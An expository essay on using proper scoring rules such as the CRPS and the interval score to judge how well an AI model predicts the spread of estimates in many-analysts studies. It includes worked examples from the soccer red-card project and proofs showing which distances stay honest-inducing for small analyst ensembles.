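# Scoring an AI model's reported range of results against the estimates of many independent analysts

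## What is being scored, and against what

In a many-analysts study, independent researchers test one hypothesis on one dataset, and the organisers compare their estimates. In the best-known case, *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues, 2018), 29 teams used the records of 2,053 soccer players and 3,147 referees to test whether referees are more likely to give red cards, which send a player off the field, to players with dark skin than to players with light skin. The organisers put every estimate on one scale, the odds ratio, on which 1 means no difference. The estimates ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a statistically significant positive effect and nine did not. The teams differed in the kind of regression they ran, how they handled repeated appearances by the same players and referees, and which variables they controlled for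 (the 29 teams used 21 different combinations).

Suppose that, before any team had reported, somebody had described this dataset and hypothesis to an AI model and asked what range of odds ratios a few dozen competent analysts would find. The model's reply is its reported range, and one can score it against the 29 estimates, which form the analyst ensemble. Weather services have scored similar forecasts for decades, using rules that give forecasters no reason to report anything other than what they believe. The question here is whether those rules still reward an honest reply when the target is a finite set of analysts' estimates, which is less obvious.

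The red-card data would make a poor test today because the results are well known. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) gave AI agents these data, among others, and some agents in pilot runs recalled the published findings instead of analysing the file they were given. A valid test needs a study whose results the model cannot have read.

### Why score a model against analysts at all

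Models are usually tested by comparing their answers with a key, but research judgment often has no key. Nobody can look up how much skin tone matters to referees, or the correct way to analyse the records. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) states that many empirical questions have no uniquely best specification. Expert opinion did not single one out in the soccer project. Teams whose plans drew consistently good ratings from their peers had a median odds ratio of 1.31, compared with 1.28 for the remaining teams.

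A set of independent analyses is the closest available target for scoring a model's reported range, because it samples what competent people do with the question. Scoring against it replaces a vague remark such as "the result is fairly robust" with a claim that can be shown to be wrong. For example, if a model reports that nearly all defensible analyses would land between 1.2 and 1.4, the 29 estimates contradict it.

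The incentive matters more for a model than for a human forecaster, since developers can train on the score. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) describes a system trained this way on probabilities of events, with the scoring rule as the only reward. If a rule gives a slightly better score to ranges that are too narrow, that kind of training would tend to produce a model that reports such ranges.

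### Three things a range could describe

A range of odds ratios around 1.3 could mean at least three things, and people often run them together.

Analytic variation is the difference between estimates that comes from the analysts' choices, with the data held fixed. Sampling error is the variation an estimate would show if someone drew new data and repeated the same analysis. The red-card estimates show that either can be large when the other is small. Two teams both reported 1.31, with 95% confidence intervals of about 1.1 to 1.6, so there was no analytic variation between them but a fair amount of sampling error. Two other teams reported 1.21 (interval 1.20 to 1.21) and 1.71 (interval 1.70 to 1.72). Taken at face value, these intervals imply almost no sampling error, yet the estimates differ by 0.5. A bigger dataset would narrow the intervals but could leave that difference unchanged.

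The standard error measures sampling error. Menkveld and colleagues (2024), in *Nonstandard Errors*, call the variation in results across researchers the nonstandard error. They had 164 teams test the same hypotheses on the same data, and the teams underestimated how much their results varied.

The third thing is uncertainty about the true quantity. It includes sampling error, doubts about the analysis, and anything that no analysis of the data can reveal. Silberzahn and colleagues warn that their archive offered no way to identify causal relations. If some unrecorded feature of players' behaviour drives the red cards, all 29 teams can agree closely and still be wrong about referee bias in the same direction. A model that predicts this should report a wide range for the true quantity and a narrow one for the analysts' estimates.

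Existing tests of AI forecasts seldom isolate the uncertainty that comes from differences between analysts. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) compares models' 80% intervals with the treatment effects that studies reported. The intervals contained 74.7% to 82.9% of the results for five models and 65.3% for GPT-5.1. The width of such an interval reflects both sampling variability and uncertainty about the underlying effect, so good coverage on this test is little evidence that a model could predict how far a second and a third analyst's estimates would differ from the first's.

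Analysts' estimates can be checked against the truth when the answer later becomes known. For example, financial analysts forecast a company's earnings per share, and then the company publishes the figure. In *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals* (2026), anchoring language models' forecasts to the analysts' consensus made them fit the distribution of analysts' forecasts better but increased their error against the published earnings. No such figure will ever appear for red cards, so a good score against the analyst ensemble is evidence that a model can predict what analysts will find but not, without further argument, that it is right about referees.

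There is also a condition on the question itself. It has to fix the quantity that analysts are to estimate, because otherwise the spread includes differences of meaning. Bertran and colleagues give the example of one analyst who reports an odds ratio and another who reports a difference in risk: both may be defensible, and the two numbers don't disagree about anything. (How much of the original red-card spread came from choices proper is in dispute; Auspurg and Brüderl (2021), in *Has the Credibility of the Social Sciences Been Credibly Destroyed?*, reanalysed the project to challenge the gloomier readings of it.)

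### Four forms of report

A single best guess doesn't quantify uncertainty. Ziegel, in *Proper scoring rules*, a set of lecture slides, names a full probability distribution, a prediction interval and a measure of variability as ways to do so. Language models make a further form natural, because one can simply ask them many times. For the soccer question the replies might look like this:

- **A distribution.** The model gives, for every value $x$, the share of analysts it expects to report an odds ratio of $x$ or less.
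- **An interval.** "80% of analysts will land between 1.0 and 1.5." In the event 24 of the 29 did, or 83%.
- **One measure of spread.** "The standard deviation of the estimates will be 0.2." The actual figure is 0.45, but it falls to 0.18 if one leaves out the two highest teams, which gives an idea of how much such a number can hide.
- **A list of estimates.** "1.0, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4, 1.6", offered as five examples of what analysts might report.

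The list can also come from repeated sampling. *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression* (2026) draws several answers to the same numerical question from one model, treats them as a distribution, and rewards each answer according to whether it improves the whole set. An answer further from the outcome than other answers can still earn a reward if the set would be too closely bunched without it.

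### Scores that reward honesty

A scoring rule takes a report and an outcome and returns a number. Conventions differ on the sign; in what follows lower is better. If a forecaster believes that the outcome follows the distribution $Q$ but reports $P$, the score to expect is $S(P,Q)$, the average of $S(P,y)$ over outcomes $y$ drawn from $Q$. The rule is *proper* if

$$S(Q,Q) \le S(P,Q) \quad \text{for all } P \text{ and } Q,$$

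so that no other report has a better expected score than the honest one. It is *strictly proper* if every other report has a worse one. "Honest" means nothing more than this match between the report and the forecaster's own probabilities. An honest forecaster can be badly informed.

Some reasonable-looking rules fail the test. Suppose an event has a 40% chance, and the penalty is the distance between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The average penalty is 0.48 for saying 0.4 but only 0.40 for saying 0, as Leutbecher (2024) works out in *Ensemble Verification II*, for a training course at the European weather centre ECMWF. Squaring the distance gives the Brier score, and the honest forecast then does better, with an average penalty of 0.24 against 0.40 for saying 0. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation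 and forecast evaluation*, credit Brier, writing in 1950, as the first to look for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not "play".

The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, carries the Brier score over from events to quantities. Pick any threshold $x$. The report implies a probability $F(x)$ that the outcome will be at or below $x$, and the outcome $y$ then settles the matter as yes or no. The CRPS adds up the Brier scores over all thresholds:

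$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \bigl(F(x) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le x\}\bigr)^2\,dx = \mathbb{E}|X-y| - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}|X-X'|.$$

Here $\mathbf{1}\{y \le x\}$ is 1 if $y \le x$ and 0 otherwise, and $X$ and $X'$ are two independent draws from the report. In the second form, the first term is the average distance between the reported values and the outcome. The second term subtracts half the average distance between the reported values themselves. This credit for spread makes the score strictly proper for distributions with a finite mean. Without it, a forecaster would do best to put all the probability on the median.

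For the five-value list above and an outcome of 1.31, the average distance to the outcome is 0.162. The average distance between two draws from the list is 0.224, counting the cases in which both draws are the same value. The score is therefore $0.162 - 0.112 = 0.050$, in the units of the odds ratio itself. (In practice one would probably work with the logarithm, since an odds ratio of 0.5 is as strong an effect as one of 2.)

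Full distributions can be hard to specify, and forecasters may quote intervals instead. For these, Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, recommend the interval score. For a central interval from $l$ to $u$ that should hold the outcome with probability $1-\alpha$, and with the sign turned so that lower is better, it is

$$\mathrm{IS}_\alpha(l,u;y) = (u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}(l-y)\,\mathbf{1}\{y<l\} + \frac{2}{\alpha}(y-u)\,\mathbf{1}\{y>u\}.$$

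The score, where lower is better, is the interval's width plus a penalty for each unit by which the outcome falls outside it. For an 80% interval, $\alpha$ is 0.2 and the penalty is 10 per unit. The interval from 1.0 to 1.5 scores 0.5 against any team whose estimate falls inside it, 1.6 against the team at 0.89, and 14.8 against the team at 2.93.

A rank histogram is a picture of many cases and doesn't return a score. Five forecast values in ascending order leave six slots: one below the lowest value, four in between, and one above the highest. With the five values listed above, an outcome of 1.31 falls into the fourth slot, between 1.3 and 1.4. The histogram shows how often outcomes fall into each slot across many questions, each with its own five values and its own outcome. If the forecast values and the outcomes come from the same distribution, each slot should receive about a sixth of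 the cases. A U shape, with cases piled up in the two outer slots, usually means that the forecasts have too little spread. *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts* (Hamill, 2001) cautions against reading the shape uncritically, because unreliable forecasts can also produce a flat histogram.

### What changes between weather and analysts

Atmospheric scientists developed much of this toolkit because of how they forecast. An ensemble prediction system takes the best estimate of the atmosphere's current state, perturbs it in several ways, runs each version forward with a numerical model, and treats the results as a sample from the distribution of future weather. Only one outcome then occurs, and a single afternoon's temperature cannot show whether the ensemble's spread was right, so forecasters average scores and count ranks over many days and places. Gneiting and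 Raftery examined a five-member ensemble for the Pacific Northwest this way, using 16,015 records of sea-level pressure. The typical error of the ensemble mean was 3.30 millibars, larger than the 2.13 expected from the spread among the members. They describe this shortfall in spread, known as underdispersion, as typical of ensemble systems, which capture only some sources of uncertainty.

The weather gives one outcome per forecast. A many-analysts study gives $k$ of them, 29 in the soccer case. The obvious adaptation is to score the report against each estimate and take the mean:

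$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{CRPS}(F, y_i).$$

Thorarinsdottir, Gneiting and Gissibl (2013), in *Using proper divergence functions to evaluate climate models*, treat the same situation for climate, where a model's simulated distribution is compared with many observations. In the soccer data, the five-value list would have scored 0.050 if only the team at 1.31 had done the study, and 1.518 if only the team at 2.93 had. Taking the mean over all 29 teams, which is 0.196, largely removes the luck of which team happened to do the work. Even one question is enough to show roughly how wide the spread of the teams' estimates was.

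The analogy is weaker in two other respects. A weather observation is close to the truth. Leutbecher writes it as the true state of the atmosphere plus an error, and one remedy he gives for the error is to add noise of the same kind to the ensemble members before comparing them with the observation. A forecast that matches the observations is right about the weather, up to that noise. Matching analysts' estimates doesn't guarantee that a model's range is right, because analysts can err in the same direction, and no one knows how large their shared error is.

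The 29 estimates all come from one dataset and one question, so they are not equivalent to 29 days of weather. A report centred in the wrong place is wrong for most of them at once, and a low score on that question could be good luck. Scoring more questions would help, but according to Bertran and colleagues, a many-analysts study takes months to years of coordination among dozens of teams, and researchers rarely run one. No collection of human analysts' estimates yet compares with the 16,015 records of sea-level pressure.

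## Proofs for a full distribution scored with the CRPS

The CRPS guarantees honesty for one outcome at a time. Thorarinsdottir and colleagues worked out when the guarantee also holds for a set of outcomes. Let $F$ be the model's reported range, and let $\hat G_k$ be the analyst ensemble, the distribution that puts probability $1/k$ on each of the $k$ estimates. A nonnegative distance $d(F,\hat G_k)$ measures how far apart the two are.

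Suppose the model believes that each analyst's estimate will be a draw from a distribution $G$. The distance is *k-proper* if

$$\mathbb{E}_G\, d(G,\hat G_k) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_G\, d(F,\hat G_k) \quad \text{for all } F \text{ and } G.$$

The expectation averages over all the ensembles of $k$ estimates that $G$ might produce. So the condition is that, before any analyst has given an estimate, no report has a smaller expected distance than $G$ itself.

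A distance that fails badly when the number of analysts, $k$, is five can be nearly harmless when $k$ is five hundred. Asymptotic propriety is a weaker condition that requires the inequality to hold only in the limit as $k$ grows, and almost every familiar distance satisfies it. Thorarinsdottir and colleagues advise against relying on it because one can rarely tell whether a given $k$ is large enough, and the soccer project had only 29 teams.

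### Why a proper score stays proper for a set of estimates

Take any proper score $s$, and let $s(F,G)$ be the expected score of the report $F$ when the outcome comes from $G$. One can turn the score into a distance by subtracting the best attainable value:

$$d(F,G) = s(F,G) - s(G,G).$$

This is how much worse $F$ does than the true distribution would have done. Thorarinsdottir and colleagues call it a score divergence, and they prove that every score divergence is k-proper for every $k$. Against an ensemble $y_1,\dots,y_k$ it equals

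$$d(F,\hat G_k) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} s(F,y_i) \;-\; s(\hat G_k,\hat G_k).$$

Now take expectations. Each $Y_i$ has distribution $G$, so each term in the sum has expectation $s(F,G)$, and so does their average. The subtracted term depends on the estimates alone, and no choice of $F$ can change it. Hence

$$\mathbb{E}_G\, d(F,\hat G_k) = s(F,G) - \mathbb{E}_G\, s(\hat G_k,\hat G_k),$$

which is smallest when $s(F,G)$ is smallest. Since $s$ is proper, that happens at $F=G$.

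For the CRPS the resulting distance is the *integrated quadratic distance*, which is the squared gap between two cumulative distributions, added up over all values:

$$d_{\mathrm{IQ}}(F,G) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\bigl(F(x)-G(x)\bigr)^2dx = \mathbb{E}|X-Y| - \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}|X-X'| - \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}|Y-Y'|.$$

Here $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from $F$, and $Y$ and $Y'$ are independent draws from $G$. Machine-learning papers usually call this distance the Cramér distance. A direct argument also shows why it works. At any fixed threshold $x$, the share of analysts whose estimates are at or below $x$ is a random number with mean $G(x)$. The mean of a random number minimizes the expected squared distance to it, so the best value to report at $x$ is $G(x)$. Reporting $F(x)$ instead adds $(F(x)-G(x))^2$ to the expected squared distance. This holds at every threshold, so the distance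 is strictly k-proper, meaning that any report that differs from $G$ does worse in expectation.

Neither argument requires the analysts to be independent. The expectation of an average is the average of the expectations, however strongly the estimates are correlated, and Thorarinsdottir and colleagues note that the estimates need only be identically distributed. This matters because analysts share textbooks, software defaults and the habits of their field. If one of them controls for a player's position, others probably will too. Such dependence makes the ensemble less informative, but it doesn't change which report is best.

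The analysts' estimates don't even need to have identical distributions, as long as the request is worded carefully. Suppose half the analysts are economists and half are psychologists, and the economists tend to find larger effects. The average expected score is then $s(F,\bar G)$, where $\bar G$ is the average of the individual distributions, and the best report is $\bar G$. Asking the model what share of the analysts will report $x$ or less, for every $x$, is asking for exactly this average.

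Other distances are also k-proper, but some detect very few differences between distributions. For example, the squared difference between the mean of the report and the mean of the ensemble is the same for a perfect report as for one with the right mean and no spread. According to Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, the integrated quadratic distance is the only available choice for real-valued quantities that is k-proper, responds to every feature of the distribution, has the same units as the quantity and reduces to the absolute error when both distributions are single points.

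### Five estimates worked through

Suppose five analysts report 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10. Consider first a model that reports this same distribution, with probability 0.2 on each value. The average distance between two independent draws from the list is 3.2, so the average CRPS over the five estimates is $3.2 - 1.6 = 1.6$.

No report can have an average CRPS below 1.6 on these five estimates, because the average equals 1.6 plus the report's integrated quadratic distance from the ensemble, and that distance cannot be negative. The 1.6 depends only on how much the analysts' estimates differ from one another.

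A model that puts all its weight on the median, 3, has no spread, so the spread term in its score is zero. Its score is the average of 2, 1, 0, 1 and 7, which is 2.2, and its distance from the ensemble is therefore 0.6. A report with equal weights on 2, 3 and 4, which leaves out the lowest and highest estimates, lies between these extremes.

| Reported range | Average CRPS over the five estimates | Distance from the ensemble | CRPS against the median alone |
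|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 10 | 1.60 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| 2, 3, 4 | 1.89 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| 3 only | 2.20 | 0.60 | 0.00 |

The last column shows the scores when an evaluator collapses the ensemble to its median and scores each report against that one number. The order reverses, with the point forecast getting a perfect 0 and the report that matched all five analysts getting 0.60.

Scoring the report against the analysts' median is an easy mistake, because many-analysts studies tend to publish a headline median and a single number is convenient to score against. The CRPS, for which lower is better, is still proper here, but it rewards an accurate forecast of the median instead of an accurate description of the individual estimates. If 29 independent analysts' estimates are normal with standard deviation 1 around a known centre, their median has a standard deviation of only about 0.23. A report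 with that centre and a standard deviation of 0.23 would score about 0.13 on average against the median, and an accurate description of the individual analysts would score about 0.25. A model trained on such scores would learn to report ranges about a quarter as wide as the analysts' spread.

Comparing distances across studies of different sizes can also be misleading. If the estimates are independent, a fully honest report has an expected distance of $\mathbb{E}|Y-Y'|/(2k)$, which is six times as large for 5 analysts as for 30. The average CRPS does not depend on $k$ in this way. The choice of measure does not matter when comparing two models on the same studies, because the two measures differ by an amount that neither model can influence.

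### Distances that reward the wrong report

The integrated quadratic distance has a close relative that looks even more natural. Instead of squaring the gap between the two cumulative distributions, one can take its absolute value and measure the area between the curves:

$$d_{\mathrm{AV}}(F,G) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty}|F(x)-G(x)|\,dx.$$

This is the 1-Wasserstein distance, also known as the earth mover's distance because it equals the least work needed to move one heap of probability into the shape of the other. It isn't k-proper. Thorarinsdottir and colleagues show this with a single analyst whose estimate is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. A report that puts all its probability at 0.5 has an expected distance of 1/4 from the estimate, while the true uniform distribution has an expected distance of 1/3, so the point forecast scores better even though it has no spread.

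With one estimate, the Wasserstein distance is the average distance between the reported values and the outcome, which is the CRPS without the term it subtracts for spread.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest vertical gap between the two curves, fails on the same example in a different way. The report with the lowest expected distance puts half the probability at 0 and half at 1, which overstates the spread. The table gives the expected distance for each report, with the integrated quadratic distance for comparison.

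| Distance | All at 0.5 | Half at 0, half at 1 | Uniform (the truth) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein (area) | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.333 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.750 |
| Integrated quadratic | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.167 |

Adding analysts reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. With two analysts, a report that puts half its weight at 1/3 and half at 2/3 has an expected Wasserstein distance of 0.198, compared with 0.229 for the true distribution. In simulations, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues found that reports with equal weight on $k$ evenly spaced values, where $k$ is the number of analysts, had a lower expected distance than the true distribution for every $k$ up to 25. For the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, they found the same problem for $k$ up to 5.

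Bellemare, Danihelka and colleagues (2017), in *The Cramer Distance as a Solution to Biased Wasserstein Gradients*, proved that for every sample size $k$ there is an uncertain target for which the report with the lowest expected Wasserstein distance contains no uncertainty. For example, suppose five independent analysts each have a 10% chance of finding a negative effect, and the model reports the share who will. On such yes-or-no outcomes, the Wasserstein distance is the absolute gap between the reported and actual shares. The chance that none of the five finds a negative effect is 59%, so the median share is 0. A report of 0% misses by 0.100 on average, while an honest report of 10% misses by 0.118. If the gaps are squared, the honest report has the lower average, 0.018 compared with 0.028.

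Under an absolute penalty, the best report at each threshold is therefore the median of the analysts' share, rather than the mean as under a squared penalty. Far out in the lower tail, where probably no analyst's estimate will fall, the median share is zero, so the best report has no tail there. For five independent analysts, this removes the outer 13% of the distribution at each end, and for 29 analysts the outer 2.4%. I expect few people would notice the loss with 29 analysts, but with five it is severe, and it removes the part of the range that a reader most needs to know about.

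The Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of probabilities, also goes wrong when it is used to score reported shares of analysts. If a quarter of analysts would find a significant effect and the study has one analyst, a report of 25% has an expected distance of 0.451, while a less accurate report of 10% does better, with 0.377. Thorarinsdottir and colleagues found the same reversal in simulations with 2, 5, 6 and 10 observations. The Hellinger distance belongs to a large family called f-divergences, and Waghmare and Ziegel point out that only one member, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, corresponds to a proper score. That score is the logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the report gave to the outcome.

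Another measure, the squared error of the report's mean divided by the report's variance, fails in the opposite direction. It penalizes an error less when the model reported more uncertainty, so a model can make the penalty arbitrarily small by reporting a large enough variance.

These faults affect evaluations now in use. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which AI systems predict how human annotators will split over questions such as whether a reply is sarcastic. Earlier rounds used cross-entropy, a proper score that averages the logarithmic score over annotators. Citing its counterintuitive behaviour, the organisers replaced it with the Wasserstein distance for ratings on a scale and the Manhattan distance (the sum of absolute gaps between probabilities) for most other labels. The rated items had only four to six annotators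 each. For yes-or-no labels, the Manhattan distance is twice the absolute gap in the five-analyst case above, so it has the same fault. One team trained its system directly on this kind of loss for irony detection and tied for first place on that dataset. The metric gave the team an incentive to make its predictions too sharp, but the published rankings don't show whether they were.

*Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* offers a similar case.

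The 2026 paper uses the Wasserstein distance to compare a language model's answers with those of human survey groups, some with only about ten respondents. It resamples the human answers to put an interval around each distance. These intervals are about 0.30 wide for the smallest groups and under 0.05 for groups of more than 300. Resampling shows how noisy each distance is but doesn't change which set of answers would minimise it, so the incentive to report a narrow range remains.

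Bellemare and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the year of a song's release as a probability distribution. Minimising the Wasserstein distance to the sampled outcomes gave clearly worse predictions than minimising the Cramér distance, even when they judged both by the Wasserstein distance. They also proved that, of all the distances that raise the gap between cumulative distributions to some power and add it up, only the squared one has a gradient that is right on average when computed from a sample.

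### When the model is unsure where the analysts will centre

So far $G$ has stood for the model's belief about a single analyst's estimate. This differs from the spread of estimates within one study whenever that belief includes uncertainty about where the study's estimates will centre.

Suppose the estimates will scatter normally with variance 1 around a common centre, and the model's uncertainty about this centre is also normal with variance 1. Any one analyst's estimate is then the sum of two independent parts, the centre and the analyst's deviation from it, so its variance is 2. The honest report is a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sqrt2$, or about 1.41, although the model is certain that the ensemble will have a standard deviation of about 1.

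The estimates in this example are not independent given the model's information, because they share an unknown centre, which gives any two of them a correlation of 0.5. But they are identically distributed, so the proof applies unchanged.

The expected scores follow from the second form of the CRPS. If the report is normal with standard deviation $\sigma$ and the outcome is normal with the same mean and variance 2, then

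$$\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{CRPS} = \frac{\sqrt{2\sigma^2+4}-\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi}}.$$

| Standard deviation of the report | Expected CRPS |
|---|---|
| 0 (a point forecast) | 1.128 |
| 0.5 | 0.915 |
| 1 (the spread within the study) | 0.818 |
| 1.41 (honest) | 0.798 |
| 2 | 0.826 |
| 2.83 | 0.927 |

The honest report is wider than the finished ensemble because part of its width covers the possibility that the analysts' estimates would all fall somewhere else. The extra width on one study is therefore not enough to call the model underconfident.

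Gneiting and Raftery describe strictly proper rules as encouraging forecasters to be careful and honest. Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025), in *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting*, object that this follows only if the forecast includes all of the forecaster's doubts. A forecaster may hold a firm opinion about the target distribution and still suspect that it is wrong, and the definition of a proper score does not guarantee that reporting the opinion is then optimal. The best report averages all the distributions the forecaster considers possible, each weighted by its probability. The normal distribution with standard deviation 1.41 is such an average over possible centres. If the spread were also uncertain, the average would include possible spreads too, and the result would have heavier tails than a normal distribution.

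### How weak the incentive is

In the table, leaving out all uncertainty about the centre raises the expected score from 0.798 to 0.818, a penalty of 2.5%. Smaller departures raise it much less, because the expected score is nearly flat around its minimum. A report with standard deviation 1.2 raises the expected score by only 0.005.

The penalty is also larger for overstating the spread than for understating it by the same factor. In the example, the penalty is 0.020 for halving the variance and 0.028 for doubling it. Buchweitz and colleagues prove that this asymmetry holds for any shape of distribution. The integrated quadratic distance is symmetric, so the distance from a report that is too wide by a factor $c$ to the truth equals the distance from the truth to the report. Shrinking both distributions by $c$ turns the report into the truth and the truth into a report that is too narrow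 by $c$. It also divides the distance by $c$, because the distance is measured in the units of the quantity. The penalty for overstating the spread by a factor $c$ is therefore exactly $c$ times the penalty for understating it by the same factor. For normal distributions, the logarithmic score penalizes understating the spread more. In the example, its penalty is 0.153 for halving the variance and 0.097 for doubling it.

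The difference can affect rankings. Among ten leading forecasters of Covid-19 deaths in the United States, Buchweitz and colleagues found that the four with the widest forecasts ranked two places higher on average under the logarithmic score than under the CRPS. The CRPS is still proper, but it slightly favours the narrower option when a model cannot hit the right width or an evaluator is choosing between two flawed models.

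An expected advantage of 0.020 is also hard to detect in data. Suppose each study has so many analysts that the chance scatter of their estimates averages out. If the centre falls exactly where the model expected, the report with standard deviation 1 scores 0.564 and the honest report scores 0.584, where lower is better. If the centre is one unit away, the honest report scores better, at 0.808 against 0.835, and at two units the scores are 1.415 and 1.536. The narrower report scores better in about 47% of studies. The honest report's average advantage comes from the minority of studies where the centre is far off, and it would take roughly 20 studies for that average to reach twice its standard error. Recruiting more analysts for one study doesn't help, because each study has only one centre.

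Haghtalab, Musco and Waggoner (2019), in *Toward a Characterization of Loss Functions for Distribution Learning*, call a score sample-proper if, on a small sample, the true distribution very probably scores better than every candidate that is far from it. A proper score doesn't necessarily have this property. Their results concern finite sets of outcomes and don't supply a sample size for the CRPS, but the distinction matters here because there are so few many-analysts studies.

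Weather forecasters have found the same weakness with far more data. Leutbecher and Haiden (2020), in *Understanding the link between ensemble mean error variance, spread-error ratio, mean error*, extend the formula above to forecasts with a systematic error and conclude that the CRPS appears rather insensitive to day-to-day variations in spread. In *A new tool to understand changes in ensemble forecast skill*, they apply it to an upgrade of the European weather centre's forecasting system that had worsened the CRPS for tropical temperatures at high altitude. A change in bias accounted for 86% of the deterioration, larger errors of the ensemble mean for 14%, and changes in spread for less than 0.1%.

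Bias can reverse the incentive. If a model always centres its report one unit too high and the analysts' estimates have a standard deviation of 1, the normal report with the best expected score has a standard deviation of about 1.48. Tuning the width on the CRPS would then make the ranges too wide, to compensate for an error that the model should correct by moving the centre. Leutbecher and Haiden warn of this effect in weather ensembles and recommend also computing the CRPS after removing the bias.

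A similar remedy for analysts is to ask the model for a second distribution, for the difference between an analyst's estimate and the mean of the ensemble. The evaluator subtracts the mean from every estimate and averages the CRPS over these differences. The differences must add up to zero, so they cannot be independent, but the proof does not require independence. An honest distribution is slightly narrower than the analysts' true spread, because each estimate pulls the mean towards itself. If the estimates are independent around their centre with standard deviation 1, the differences have a standard deviation of 0.89 for five analysts and 0.98 for 29. Uncertainty about the centre no longer affects the score, which depends only on the model's forecast of analytic variation.

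## Proofs for intervals and single measures of spread

A model that reports an 80% interval gives two numbers instead of a whole distribution. Under the interval score, the best report is two quantiles of the analysts' distribution, and the score doesn't reward accuracy about anything else in that distribution.

To see why, let $G$ again be the model's distribution for one analyst's estimate, and suppose the model raises the lower endpoint $l$ by a small amount $\delta$. The interval becomes narrower, which saves $\delta$ whatever the analyst reports. If the estimate falls below $l$, however, the miss grows by $\delta$ and the penalty by $2\delta/\alpha$. The expected score changes by

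$$\delta\left(\frac{2}{\alpha}\,G(l)-1\right),$$

which is an improvement as long as $G(l)$ is below $\alpha/2$. The best lower endpoint is therefore the value that a share $\alpha/2$ of analysts fall below. By the same argument, the best upper endpoint is the value that a share $\alpha/2$ exceed. For an 80% interval these are the 10% and 90% quantiles. Averaging the score over $k$ analysts leaves the optimum where it is, even if their estimates are correlated, for the same reason as with the CRPS.

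The five estimates 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 show the trade-off. For a 50% interval the penalty is 4 per unit.

| Reported 50% interval | Width | Average penalty | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 3 | 0 | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| 2 to 4 | 2 | 5.6 | 7.6 |
| 1 to 4 | 3 | 4.8 | 7.8 |
| 1 to 10 | 9 | 0 | 9.0 |

The interval from 2 to 4 is the best possible interval here, and it would still be the best if the last analyst had reported 100 instead of 10. The best endpoints depend only on how many estimates lie on each side of them, although the score also depends on how far estimates fall outside the interval.

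For the red-card study, the 80% interval from 1.0 to 1.5 scores 1.59 on average over the 29 teams. The best interval in hindsight, from 1.02 to 1.71, scores 1.58. The interval from 1.2 to 1.4 is less than half as wide as either and contains barely half the estimates, yet it scores 1.76. As with the CRPS, the score changes little near its optimum. The two teams with the highest estimates account for 0.97 of the 1.59.

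### Requests that no score can enforce

An evaluator who wants an 80% interval does better to ask for two values, one that 10% of the analysts' estimates will fall below and one that 10% will exceed, than to ask for "a range that will contain 80% of the analysts' estimates". Many intervals fit the second description, and *Scoring Interval Forecasts* (Brehmer and Gneiting, 2020) shows that no score has all of those intervals, and no others, as its best reports.

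Asking for the shortest interval with 80% coverage doesn't work either. Suppose a model believes that 80% of analysts' estimates will be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the rest evenly between 2 and 5. The shortest 80% interval runs from 0 to 1. If the model then gives a 1% chance to the 80% being spread evenly between 0 and 2 instead, the interval from 0 to 1 holds only 79.6% of the probability, and the shortest 80% interval becomes the one from 0 to 2. But expected scores change gradually as beliefs change, so if the shorter interval had a clearly better expected score before this small shift, it would still have a better one afterwards. Brehmer and Gneiting extend the result to much broader classes of distributions, though they leave open whether it holds for mixtures of normal distributions.

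One alternative that works is to fix the interval's width, say at 0.2 on the odds-ratio scale, and ask the model to place the interval where it will contain the most analysts' estimates. The number of estimates that fall outside is then a proper score and, according to Brehmer and Gneiting, essentially the only one. It tests whether the model can predict where the estimates will cluster, but the model no longer sets the interval's width.

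Small ensembles also produce ties. For a 60% interval on the five estimates above, the intervals 2 to 4, 1 to 4, 2 to 10 and 1 to 10 all score 9, although they contain between three and five of the estimates. These ties don't affect which report has the best expected score if the model's beliefs are spread smoothly over the possible values, but they do matter when analysts' results are counts or rounded numbers.

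### Why coverage alone can be gamed

Evaluators often report only coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside the intervals. An interval from minus infinity to plus infinity always has perfect coverage. Requiring coverage to equal the stated 80% doesn't rule out uninformative intervals, because a model can report that same interval for four studies out of five and an empty one for the fifth. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) describes this construction and calls it meaningless, since the intervals contain no information about the data.

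The interval score, for which lower is better, penalizes a model that reaches the right coverage by mixing intervals that are too wide with intervals that are too narrow. Suppose the analysts' estimates are normally distributed with a known centre and a standard deviation of 1. A model that always reports the true central 80% interval gives a width of 2.56 and has an expected score of 3.5. A model that reports plus or minus 10 around the centre in 80% of studies, and only the centre point in the rest, also has 80% coverage, but its expected score is 17.6.

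Coverage can also be the same for different reports within one study. The intervals 1 to 3, 2 to 4 and 3 to 10 each contain three of the five estimates above, but as 50% intervals they score 8.4, 7.6 and 9.4.

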